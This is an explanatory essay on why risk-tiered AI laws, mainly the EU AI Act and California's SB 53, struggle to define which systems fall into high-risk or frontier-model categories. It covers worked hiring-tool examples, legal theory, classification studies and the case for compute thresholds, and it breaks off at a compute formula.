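# Why risk-tiered AI rules struggle to say which systems they cover

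## What a risk-tiered AI rule asks before any duty applies

Risk-tiered AI regulation sorts AI systems into legal categories, called risk tiers, according to the harm they could do, and attaches heavier duties to the more dangerous tiers. The main example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk and allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. For limited-risk systems the main duty is openness about the use of AI, and the Act does not regulate systems below that level.

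Tiers are meant to keep duties proportionate to risk, because uniform duties would be too heavy for a spam filter or too light for hiring software. The Commission holds that most AI systems pose little or no risk, while a few can do serious harm to people who may never learn why. A rejected job applicant, for instance, often cannot find out how the software reached its result.

Under this design, a company's duties depend almost entirely on how its system is classified. Hiring software in the high-risk tier requires risk assessment, technical documentation, bias testing, human oversight and continuous monitoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026). A similar product just below the line requires almost none of this. A provider that wrongly keeps a system out of the tier risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover,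 according to Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, and leaves the people the system judges without protection. Wrongly including a system leads to unnecessary compliance costs, which the Commission estimates at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, as reported in Mills' *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026).

### One hiring tool, question by question

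For example, a software company might sell employers a program that reads the CVs submitted for a vacancy, compares each one with the job description, scores every applicant and shows the recruiter the top five. Under the Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system in its work.

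First, the program has to be an AI system. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence their surroundings. A program trained on old hiring records to identify promising CVs meets that description. Some software does not, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also exclude some automated decision-making. A filter that uses a human-written rule to discard every applicant without a driving licence probably does not qualify.

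The next question is scope, the set of systems, models or companies that a rule covers. Article 2 sets the Act's scope, which can include companies with head offices outside the EU. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that a US or UK company may be directly subject to the rules if it uses an AI recruitment tool on candidates based in the EU.

Article 5 then bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Ranking CVs is not one of them. But if the provider added a video interview that read applicants' feelings from their faces, the ban on emotion recognition could apply, and documentation would not excuse a breach.

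A system that Article 5 does not ban can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), is through product safety law. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The CV tool is not part of any regulated product, so Article 6(1) does not cover it.

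A system can also qualify as high-risk because its use is on a list. Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, which names eight areas, including education, policing and border control, and sets out the only uses that count within each. Under employment, Annex III includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which describes the CV tool exactly.

Whether a system falls within a listed use depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A kitchen knife's intended purpose is preparing food, even if its owner opens paint tins with it. The European Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to this question. In its example, a tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk even though recruiters may overrule the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their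 decision.

There is still a way out. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not pose a "significant risk" of harm. That phrase is a standard: a rule stated as an aim or quality, which someone must judge case by case. "Drive with care" is a standard, and a court may have to decide what care meant on an icy morning. The Act gives the phrase some shape through four conditions, any one of which is enough. The system may

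- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

Under the Commission's interpretation, a provider does not assess the risk separately once its system meets a condition, but it must read the conditions narrowly, and the system must not materially influence the outcome.

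A tool that picks the top five applicants plainly influences the outcome. Profiling probably rules out the exemption too, since Article 6(3) denies it to any system that automatically uses personal data to evaluate things about people, such as their performance at work. The same company might also sell a product that extracts information from incoming CVs into a database that recruiters can search. The worked examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page exempt that product as a narrow procedural task. The employer and the CVs could be the same for both products, and the difference is that the first one scores applicants. Selling the extraction and scoring functions as separate modules would not secure the exemption, because the Commission assesses components as one system when together they shape a decision about a person.

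The provider makes this judgement itself. Under Article 6(4) it must document its reasoning before the product goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can later ask for this documentation and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

Transparency duties come last, and they apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 50 requires, among other things, that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. If either product came with a chat assistant that answered applicants' questions, applicants would have to be told that they were talking to a machine, even in the case of the exempt CV database. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with no postponement.

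### Models go through a different sort

All of these questions concern systems, meaning usable products. The CV tool may well run on a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The top model tier is for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a set figure.

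The compute threshold is a bright-line rule, meaning that applying it requires only a fact that someone can check. A speed limit of 50 km/h is also a bright-line rule, because a radar gun can show whether a driver broke it. Compute is a proxy for capability, an easily measured substitute for what the law is meant to address. A minimum driving age similarly uses age as a proxy for good judgement behind the wheel. The model's place in the top tier is a presumption, a conclusion that holds unless the affected party disproves it. A court may, for example, presume that a posted letter arrived unless the addressee shows that it did not.

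A rule that relies on a proxy can be over-inclusive, covering cases that do not deserve coverage, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. A minimum driving age is both, since it keeps a careful sixteen-year-old off the road and lets a reckless forty-year-old drive. Lists have the same weakness. Annex III covers a CV ranker however well its provider built it, and leaves out any harmful use not on the list until the Commission adds it.

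A chat assistant built on a general-purpose model counts as a system, so the questions about systems apply to it. If a provider presents an assistant as fit for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. An employer can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 by turning an assistant that was not high-risk into a tool for ranking job applicants.

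### When the duties start

The CV tool is classed as high-risk, but the high-risk duties do not apply to it yet. The original Act would have applied them to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
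| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to disclose AI interactions |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
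| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products under Annex I |

The legislators' stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Companies that followed the standards were supposed to be presumed compliant, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

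The Commission had proposed making the start of the duties depend on its own decision that the standards and compliance tools were ready. The Council and the Parliament refused and wrote fixed dates into the law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations. Under the law, a CV ranker that reaches the market in November 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly, while the same product launched in January 2028 must meet all of them. Of the earlier systems, only those intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by 2 August 2030.

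The Commission was also late with guidance on how to classify systems. Article 6(5) required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. The IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* identifies this delay as a key factor in the hurried passage of the Omnibus. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December 2026. Even if adopted, the guidelines would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

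## Why the definitions leave so many systems in doubt

A provider can be unsure of its system's tier because it lacks a fact about the system or its customers, such as whether a hospital will use a scheduling tool to decide which patients see a doctor first. It can also have all the facts and still not know whether the law's wording covers them. A rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether a complete technical file would settle the matter. If it would, better documentation removes the doubt. If two competent lawyers could read the same file and disagree, the doubt lasts until a legislator, regulator or court decides what the words mean. The AI Act raises both kinds of doubt, often about the same product.

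### Words with a clear core and an unclear edge

In a 1958 article, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars. It is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, and inspecting the roller skates more closely would not settle the question. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this uncertainty the "open texture" of law.

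Hart thought that even carefully drafted rules leave some cases in doubt, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. If a child brings an electric toy car to a park that bans vehicles, somebody has to decide for the first time whether the park's quiet matters more than the child's enjoyment. AI legislation is very vulnerable to this problem. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Council and the Parliament had to add one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the Act.

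The American legal scholar Lon Fuller objected, also in 1958, that readers settle such cases by considering what a rule is for. He imagined veterans who want to set up a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the rule was aimed at it. Considering purpose helps with the AI Act too, but only to a degree, because the Act's purposes conflict. Its drafters wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and they also wanted companies to adopt AI. If a product is borderline, its provider can appeal to the aim of adoption and a regulator to the aim of protection.

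The first difficulty is the term "AI system", which determines whether the Act applies. Under Article 3(1), an AI system works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may" adapt after deployment, so neither autonomy nor adaptiveness excludes much. Whether a system is covered therefore depends mostly on whether it "infers" from its input how to produce its output. A neural network trained to spot tumours does this, but a spreadsheet that adds up invoices does not.

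A bank might predict whether an applicant will repay a loan with software that multiplies five figures, such as income and existing debt, by fixed weights and adds up the results. Years ago, a statistician used a computer program to fit those weights to past loans. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition treat machine learning as AI, and fitting weights to data is a simple form of machine learning. But the guidelines also exclude certain systems because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output", and a formula that adds up five weighted numbers has very little such capacity. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) points out that the Commission left "limited capacity" undefined. Because Annex III lists the credit scoring of individuals, the bank's formula is either high-risk or outside the Act altogether.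 More facts about the system would not settle which, since anyone at the bank can already see the whole formula.

### One term with several definitions

Some words cause doubt because other laws already use them differently. The product safety route into the high-risk tier depends on the term "safety component". Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The EU's Machinery Regulation also defines "safety component", but requires a component to meet all four of its conditions: it must have a safety function, its maker must sell it separately, its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place.

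Suppose a crane has an AI controller that plans the fastest path for each load. The controller is not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, because its purpose is speed and the crane cannot work without it. But the AI Act would count it as one, because its failure could swing a load into a worker. An engineer used to machinery law may apply the definition she knows, and Schnitzer and colleagues warn that practitioners can misclassify systems this way without noticing.

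The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address part of the problem. They treat the AI Act's definition of "safety component" as independent, so definitions in other product laws do not affect classification under Article 6(1). They also explain that a provider's stated purpose can determine whether a component has a safety function, because that depends on intent, but not whether its failure would be dangerous, because that depends on the consequences.

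The draft illustrates this with household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion is meant to improve energy efficiency, which is not a safety function, but it is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. An AI system that only adjusts the heating schedule to the family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill.

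The draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure, and it counts an increase in hazard as endangerment, but it doesn't specify how likely the danger has to be. Backup systems make this harder to settle. The German initiative appliedAI asked in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) whether an AI system that controls a gas plant's energy supply is still a safety component if an independent system takes over whenever it fails. The Commission's emphasis on the product's design suggests that backups count in the maker's favour, but a cautious maker would hesitate to rely on that.

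It can also be unclear where a product ends. The same study describes cameras beside a railway line that photograph passing wagons while AI software looks for damage. The cameras are not part of the train or the track, so on a narrow reading they are not a component of either. Yet if the software misses a cracked part, people could die. The draft guidelines now list detecting a need for maintenance as a possible safety function if neglecting that maintenance could hurt someone. That clarifies the function, but whether a trackside camera is a "component" of a wagon still depends on how that word is defined.

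### The same software in different tiers

A café chain buys software that plans staff shifts. If the program predicts customer numbers from the weather and past sales and proposes six people for Saturday morning, it is probably low-risk. If it assigns the fastest baristas to the busiest hours, it may well be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. The two versions could have almost identical code and differ only in their settings. Shift planning is one of the borderline cases in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups.

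The Institute found the same pattern in other cases. Software that predicts when a factory machine will need repair may be low-risk, but the same method may be high-risk when applied to wind turbines, because they can be critical infrastructure. Document analysis might be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing.

Here the doubt is mostly about facts that depend on the customer, but the provider has to classify the product before selling it. The Act deals with this by relying on the intended purpose, which the provider states itself, much as the maker of a medical device does. The European Commission therefore expects providers to describe a system's functions and uses clearly enough to leave no ambiguity about its scope.

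The café software's classification therefore depends on what its manual says. If the manual offers ranking baristas by speed as an option, the intended purpose includes a high-risk use, even for customers who never switch it on. If the manual leaves it out and a customer adds the feature, the customer may take on the provider's duties. This method works well for a product with one use. The appliedAI Institute for Europe warns that a system might not always have a single intended purpose, since startups often operate across sectors. A general-purpose assistant has more uses than any provider could list.

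### An exception that providers apply to themselves

A provider decides for itself whether its listed system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exception, and not qualifying is much more expensive. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe this as letting providers "declassify" their systems.

Recital 53 of the Act gives the example of a program that compares a teacher's finished marks with the teacher's usual grading pattern and flags any that look inconsistent. Because the teacher has already marked the work, the program fits the condition about detecting departures from past decisions, but only if it does not replace or influence the teacher's assessment without proper human review. Some teachers will reread each flagged essay, while others who are short of time will change the mark just to clear the flag. The provider has to judge how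 its customers will respond before it sells the program.

Article 6(3) can be read in two ways. It exempts a system that meets any one of the four conditions, which suggests that the provider need not assess risk separately. Gasiola and colleagues instead treat the conditions as indications that a significant risk is absent, and read the exception as requiring a concrete risk assessment for each system. The difference matters for a system that meets a condition but is still dangerous, which would be exempt under the first reading, while under the second its provider would still have to consider the harm. The Commission can also add conditions or change the existing ones.

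Commentators also disagree about how providers will use the exception. Gasiola and colleagues expect some to classify their systems too low, because higher tiers carry more duties. appliedAI's 2023 study, which examined a draft without the exception, predicted that companies in doubt would rather choose the high-risk tier to avoid trouble. Both could be right, because a startup short of money has more to fear from the paperwork than a bank with a large compliance department, which would worry more about a fine. Nobody can count real decisions yet, because the duties for listed uses do not start until December 2027.

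### Systems that change after classification

Even a correct classification can go out of date. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes an AI system that sorts patients in a hospital emergency department into low and high priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the patients no longer resemble those in the training data, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups and a new way of explaining results, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is still the same system, but many clinicians think it is a new one that needs a new assessment.

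The legal term for the dividing line is "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system that undergoes one needs a new conformity assessment. In Ferrario's case the purpose is unchanged, so the answer depends on what the provider planned and whether the updates affected compliance. The provider may not know all the relevant facts, given what the hospital's engineers did. The answer also depends on how the definition is interpreted, because almost any retraining affects accuracy or fairness a little and the definition sets no threshold.

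Ferrario proposes that an AI system stays the same as long as it keeps its function, the commitments that make it trustworthy (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability) and the level at which it meets them. By that measure the hospital's system has probably become a new one, unless the provider had planned the changes in advance. The criterion makes the assumptions behind such decisions easier to inspect, but it would be difficult to apply, because reasonable people could weigh accuracy, fairness and explainability differently when combining them into a single level. Ferrario offers it as a conceptual tool and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

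The issue will matter most for systems that reach the market before December 2027, which are exempt from the high-risk duties only until their design changes significantly. Recital 177 equates such a change with a substantial modification. A provider that updates its software every week therefore has to decide with each update whether the system has lost its exemption.

### Why measuring the risk does not settle it

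The tiers are meant to reflect risk, but measuring risk directly would not settle these arguments. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola and colleagues show that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable meanings, and that the choice between them changes which systems count as high-risk.

The Act does not specify which event the probability refers to. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. With AI, the event might be harm in a single interaction, which is usually unlikely, or harm to anyone during a year, which can be close to certain for a popular product.

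Two invented systems show how much this matters. The first is a social feed that makes 50 million post recommendations a year. One in 10,000 leaves the reader distressed for an evening, a harm scored at 1 point. The second is a hospital triage tool that sorts 200,000 patients a year. One sorting in a million causes a lasting injury, a harm scored at 1,000 points. The cut-offs in the table are also invented, because the Act contains none.

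| Way of measuring | Cut-off for high risk | Social feed | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per use | 0.0005 points | 0.0001, below | 0.001, above |
| Expected harm per year | 1,000 points | 5,000, above | 200, below |
| Severity first, then chance of any harm in a year | 100 points, then 1% | 1 point, drops out | 1,000 points and 18%, above |

Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. For the triage tool, that is 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001 points per use, or 200 points over 200,000 patients. The 18% is the chance of at least one injury in a year, 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^200,000. The triage tool is ten times riskier than the feed per use, but the feed is twenty-five times riskier per year. Changing the cut-offs would not alter either ranking.

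The last row follows what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach. The regulator first judges how bad the harm would be, then estimates probability only for systems whose harm would be severe enough. This saves effort because probability is hard to estimate. A regulator that instead began with probability, and kept only systems with at least an even chance of harming someone within a year, would keep the feed and exclude the triage tool.

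The regulator also has to choose the point values. If it valued a lasting injury at 10,000 points, the triage tool would score 2,000 a year and pass the annual cut-off as well. There is some practice in setting values for injuries, but very little for a loss of privacy or an unfair trial. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on the Act's effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes put a monetary value on violations of rights in individual cases. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Because money is a poor measure of some rights, Gasiola and colleagues suggest that regulators rank interferences from less to more serious without pricing them.

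They also argue that the Act already puts severity first. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, regardless of how likely harm is in a given case. Annex III lists uses in which a mistake would be serious, and probability is considered later, when Article 6(3) exempts the harmless ones. The invented systems fit this account, since Annex III includes emergency triage and does not mention social feeds. The rule on emotion recognition at work fits less well, because the Act bans it in general but allows it for medical or safety reasons, though the intrusion on the worker is much the same. To explain this, the three researchers add a balancing exercise, in which regulators weigh the expected harm against the benefits of the purpose, the reduction in harm that regulation would bring and the costs of regulating. This describes the Act better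 than severity alone, but it gives people more quantities to disagree about.

Providers can exploit this doubt by choosing the method of measurement that gives the lowest risk, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking." In the example, the feed's provider would count harm per use and the triage tool's provider would count expected harm per year. Each could defend its calculation, and neither system would be high-risk.

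Testing gives providers another way to reach a low risk score. Suppose the triage tool's provider tests it on 1,000 patients. At one injury per million, there is a 99.9% chance that no injury occurs in the test. If the provider then estimates probability as the share of tests that ended in harm, it gets zero, and the risk score is zero whatever the severity. A cautious assessor would instead apply a common rule of thumb that when an event has not occurred in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.3%, which for 200,000 patients a year means up to 600 injuries, or 600,000 points. The true figure is 200 points. A provider that uses the first method also has a reason to test as little as possible, because a larger test is more likely to find an injury.

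The Act limits how far providers can use risk estimates to avoid classification, because lists of uses and products decide most cases. Estimates still matter for the Article 6(3) exception, for some of the bans (which depend on whether significant harm is likely) and for the risk management that high-risk systems need after classification. If meeting one condition is enough for the exception, disputes will depend less on calculations and more on the meaning of words such as "narrow" and "preparatory". The researchers propose requiring estimates under several interpretations at once, which would make it harder to rely on a favourable one but would create more work for everyone.

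### How often classification fails

Several studies have tried to classify real systems, and their headline figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

appliedAI's 2023 study is now of historical interest, since it worked with drafts of the law. Its researchers took 106 AI systems from a public library of examples in ordinary business functions, such as marketing, purchasing and accounting. They classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and one system as possibly prohibited. For the remaining 40% they could not tell, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

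The doubt affected seven of the ten systems in accounting and finance, but only one of the ten in human resources, where the draft named the typical uses outright. In accounting, much of the uncertainty came from the phrase "on behalf of" law enforcement authorities. One system checked employees' expense claims for duplicates and breaches of policy. Since companies must follow financial rules and a breach can be a crime, the researchers could not rule out that the software was detecting crime on the state's behalf. They had similar trouble with a recipe chatbot from the food brand Maggi, which learns a user's tastes and then gives instructions, such as how to peel a pineapple. This could count as allocating tasks according to personal characteristics, which the draft covered.

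The study reports that, in discussions with the European institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed likely to count as low-risk. Nearly all of the cases it describes in detail are unclear because the meaning of a term is in doubt. The study also acknowledges that its descriptions were short, and that more detail might have reduced the 40% figure. Legislators later settled some of these points. The final Act defines "critical infrastructure" by reference to an EU directive, as the study had recommended, but it still does not define "task".

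The appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2026 study is larger and covers the Act as adopted in 2024. Its researchers used an AI model with web search to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German startups. Five language models classified each use by majority vote, and human reviewers checked every result. The reviewers gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use. They could not classify 69 startups (11%), and they placed 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) in the high-risk tier. In 2021 the Commission had estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The Institute concludes that this estimate does not hold for German startups.

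That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the Commission counted applications and the Institute counted companies. The average startup in the sample had about four uses. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the four was high-risk would be 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. A company's products tend to resemble one another, so the real calculation is messier, but a quarter of startups could have a high-risk use even if the share of high-risk applications were well inside the Commission's range. The reviewers also ignored the Article 6(3) exception, because there was no guidance on it at the time, and some of the 142 would probably qualify for it. But a few of the 69 unclassified startups may also be high-risk.

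Most of the Institute's doubts were about the facts of each system. One startup described a tool that scans the world's news but did not make clear whether it only finds articles or also writes summaries, which would bring transparency duties. Another tracks human movement on video for sports clubs and medical clinics, and the reviewers could not tell whether its software can also identify individuals. Both startups could quickly answer these questions. A third startup's software analyses lithium-ion batteries, and its tier depends on where customers use it and whether it performs a safety function there.

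So the 11% probably overstates how many providers are in doubt for lack of information. It is a poor measure of doubt over the Act's wording, because when reviewers disagreed with a label or with each other, they discussed it and recorded the most reasonable tier. A startup therefore counts as classified even if the reviewers disagreed about it. The five models' votes would have put 197 startups in the high-risk tier, and human review reduced that to 142. For the same reason, the fall from 40% unclear in 2023 to 11% in 2026 is not evidence that the final Act is clearer than the drafts. The two figures also come from different samples.

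Schnitzer and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, studied people who know their own systems. They built a web tool that guides users through the Act's classification questions and tested it with employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first phase, they watched 11 practitioners each classify a real AI system. In the second, 67 practitioners used the tool on their own and filled in a questionnaire.

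Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about other EU product laws and whether those laws require a third-party conformity assessment. To answer it, a practitioner has to know the scope and procedures of some 20 separate laws. The answer often exists, but the practitioner does not know where to find it. A good lawyer or a better guide could remove much of this difficulty, which is different from the problem of a vague word or a missing fact about the system.

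In the observed sessions, by contrast, participants had trouble with terms including "AI system", "safety component" and "direct interaction with natural persons". Several also misclassified systems under the list of bans because they considered possible misuse instead of intended use. Participants with a clearly defined product were more confident than those whose product was still in development or did many things. Only half of those who answered a follow-up questionnaire felt able to classify a system on their own with the tool.

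The study measured reported difficulty, so it does not show how many of the 67 reached the wrong tier. A person who confidently applied the wrong definition of "safety component" would report no difficulty. The participants all came from one large company, and the researchers finished collecting data before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The tool also gave its users definitions and examples, and many companies will have less help.

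*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test of an open-source tool that reads a system's documentation and derives its risk tier. Five experts in AI ethics also classified two systems themselves. All five placed the first, which ranks CVs, in the high-risk tier. The second marks out organs in medical scans and predicts statistics about the patient's body. Three experts considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell.

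The tool had classified the scan software as biometric categorisation, or sorting people into groups by their bodily data. Two of the experts said the documentation alone did not support this. The Act bans some biometric categorisation, such as inferring a person's race, and lists other forms as high-risk, so an expert who accepts the label could easily conclude that the software is prohibited.

The test cannot show how common such splits are, because the researchers chose the scan software for its disputable classification. None of the experts was a lawyer, and all of them saw the tool's answer before giving their own, which should have pushed them towards agreement. The split also came partly from thin documentation, not just from wording, as the tool found no value for 39 of the 44 facts it looks for. But the CV ranker's documentation was nearly as thin, with 38 facts missing, and all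 five experts still agreed on how to classify it, probably because Annex III explicitly names the filtering of job applications.

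## The case for bright lines

Supporters of bright lines want legislators to make classification as easy as it is for the CV ranker wherever they can, and they believe a numerical threshold can do this for large AI models.

The case for bright lines is strongest when a company is still planning a model. Nobody can test whether a model that does not exist yet will be able to write malware. But the company has already reserved its chips and decided how long to run them, so it can estimate how much arithmetic the training will take. If the legal threshold is an amount of arithmetic, the company knows which duties will follow before it spends the money, and it can budget for them or train a smaller model. California wrote this aim into Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), its 2025 law on the most advanced models, which requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change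 the law's definitions. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law applies to them, how simple the check is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

A numerical threshold also saves the regulator work. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators can concentrate on five to ten companies, each of which can manage the largest kind of training run only once or twice a year. That comes to 5 to 20 notices a year, which a small office could read. An agency that had to decide which models were "dangerous" would need specialists in biology and computer security for every model that might qualify.

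A bright line helps small developers because they can quickly tell that the law doesn't cover them. The legislature's findings in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Belfield adds that an organisation rich enough for an enormous training run can usually afford the scrutiny that comes with it. The Reason Foundation, a think tank generally wary of regulation, makes a similar case in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, but warns that the law's value depends on California keeping its definition of the frontier up to date.

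A bright line also gives companies and politicians less room to influence which models a rule covers. The companies that train the largest models are few, rich and politically connected, and governments often want them to succeed. If an official decides model by model which ones are dangerous, a company can lobby for a favourable decision and a hostile minister can threaten an unfavourable one. Both are harder to do when the only issue is whether a total exceeds a figure. California's legislators also limited who could change the figure. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and instead had a state department make annual recommendations to the Legislature. Lobbyists can still press for a different number, but only while legislators or officials are writing the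 rule, and any change they win applies to their competitors too.

### What it costs to write a rule and to apply it

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. A speed limit settles it in advance, while "drive with care" leaves it to drivers and judges. Rules therefore usually take more work to write than standards but less to apply. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

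Whether a detailed rule is cheaper than a standard depends on how often the same question comes up, because the rule is written once but saves money each time it is applied. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a detailed rule about hiring software costs €2 million to write and €1,000 to apply to each product, while a standard costs €200,000 to write and €10,000 to apply. The rule costs €1.8 million more at the start and saves €9,000 per product, so it pays for itself after 200 products. For 5,000 hiring tools, the rule would cost €7 million in total and the standard €50.2 million. For 30 frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models of their day, the standard would be cheaper at the same costs, at €500,000 against €2.03 million.

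On a first reading, Kaplow's argument supports bright lines for hiring tools and open standards for frontier models. The AI Act does nearly the reverse, setting a numerical threshold for the models and letting providers of hiring tools argue about whether their product poses a "significant risk".

More realistic costs change the result for frontier models. A compute threshold takes one sentence to write, whereas a good rule about hiring software has to cover rankings, filters, interviews and shift plans. Judging a frontier model case by case is also far more expensive than judging a CV tool, because it can take weeks of expert testing. If the threshold cost €300,000 to write and each individual judgement cost €500,000, the threshold would pay for itself with the first model.

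Everyone who trains or alters a model has to find out whether the rules apply, including the many whose models are not covered, so the question arises more often than the number of covered models suggests. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for conditions that are "simple to check".

This calculation leaves out the cost of revising the rule and the harm from misclassifying models. A threshold drawn around the frontier goes out of date as the frontier moves, and each revision, perhaps every two years, costs money. Misclassifying one very dangerous model could also do damage that outweighs all the money a simple rule saves, so such a rule is worthwhile only if it classifies most models correctly.

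For hiring tools, it is hard to find a suitable numerical threshold at all. Training compute will not work, because a formula like the bank's five-weight credit score takes almost no computing to produce. But Kaplow distinguishes between how early a law gets its content and how simple it is, so a rule can be long and detailed, as many tax rules are. The frequency of hiring questions therefore supports naming the covered uses precisely and publishing worked examples, as the Commission has begun to do. Each example showing that a CV database is exempt, or that a ranking tool is not, saves the next provider from paying a lawyer to answer the same question.

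### How to count training compute

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to predict what comes next. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total for a dense model, in which every parameter helps to process every token, is therefore roughly

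training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

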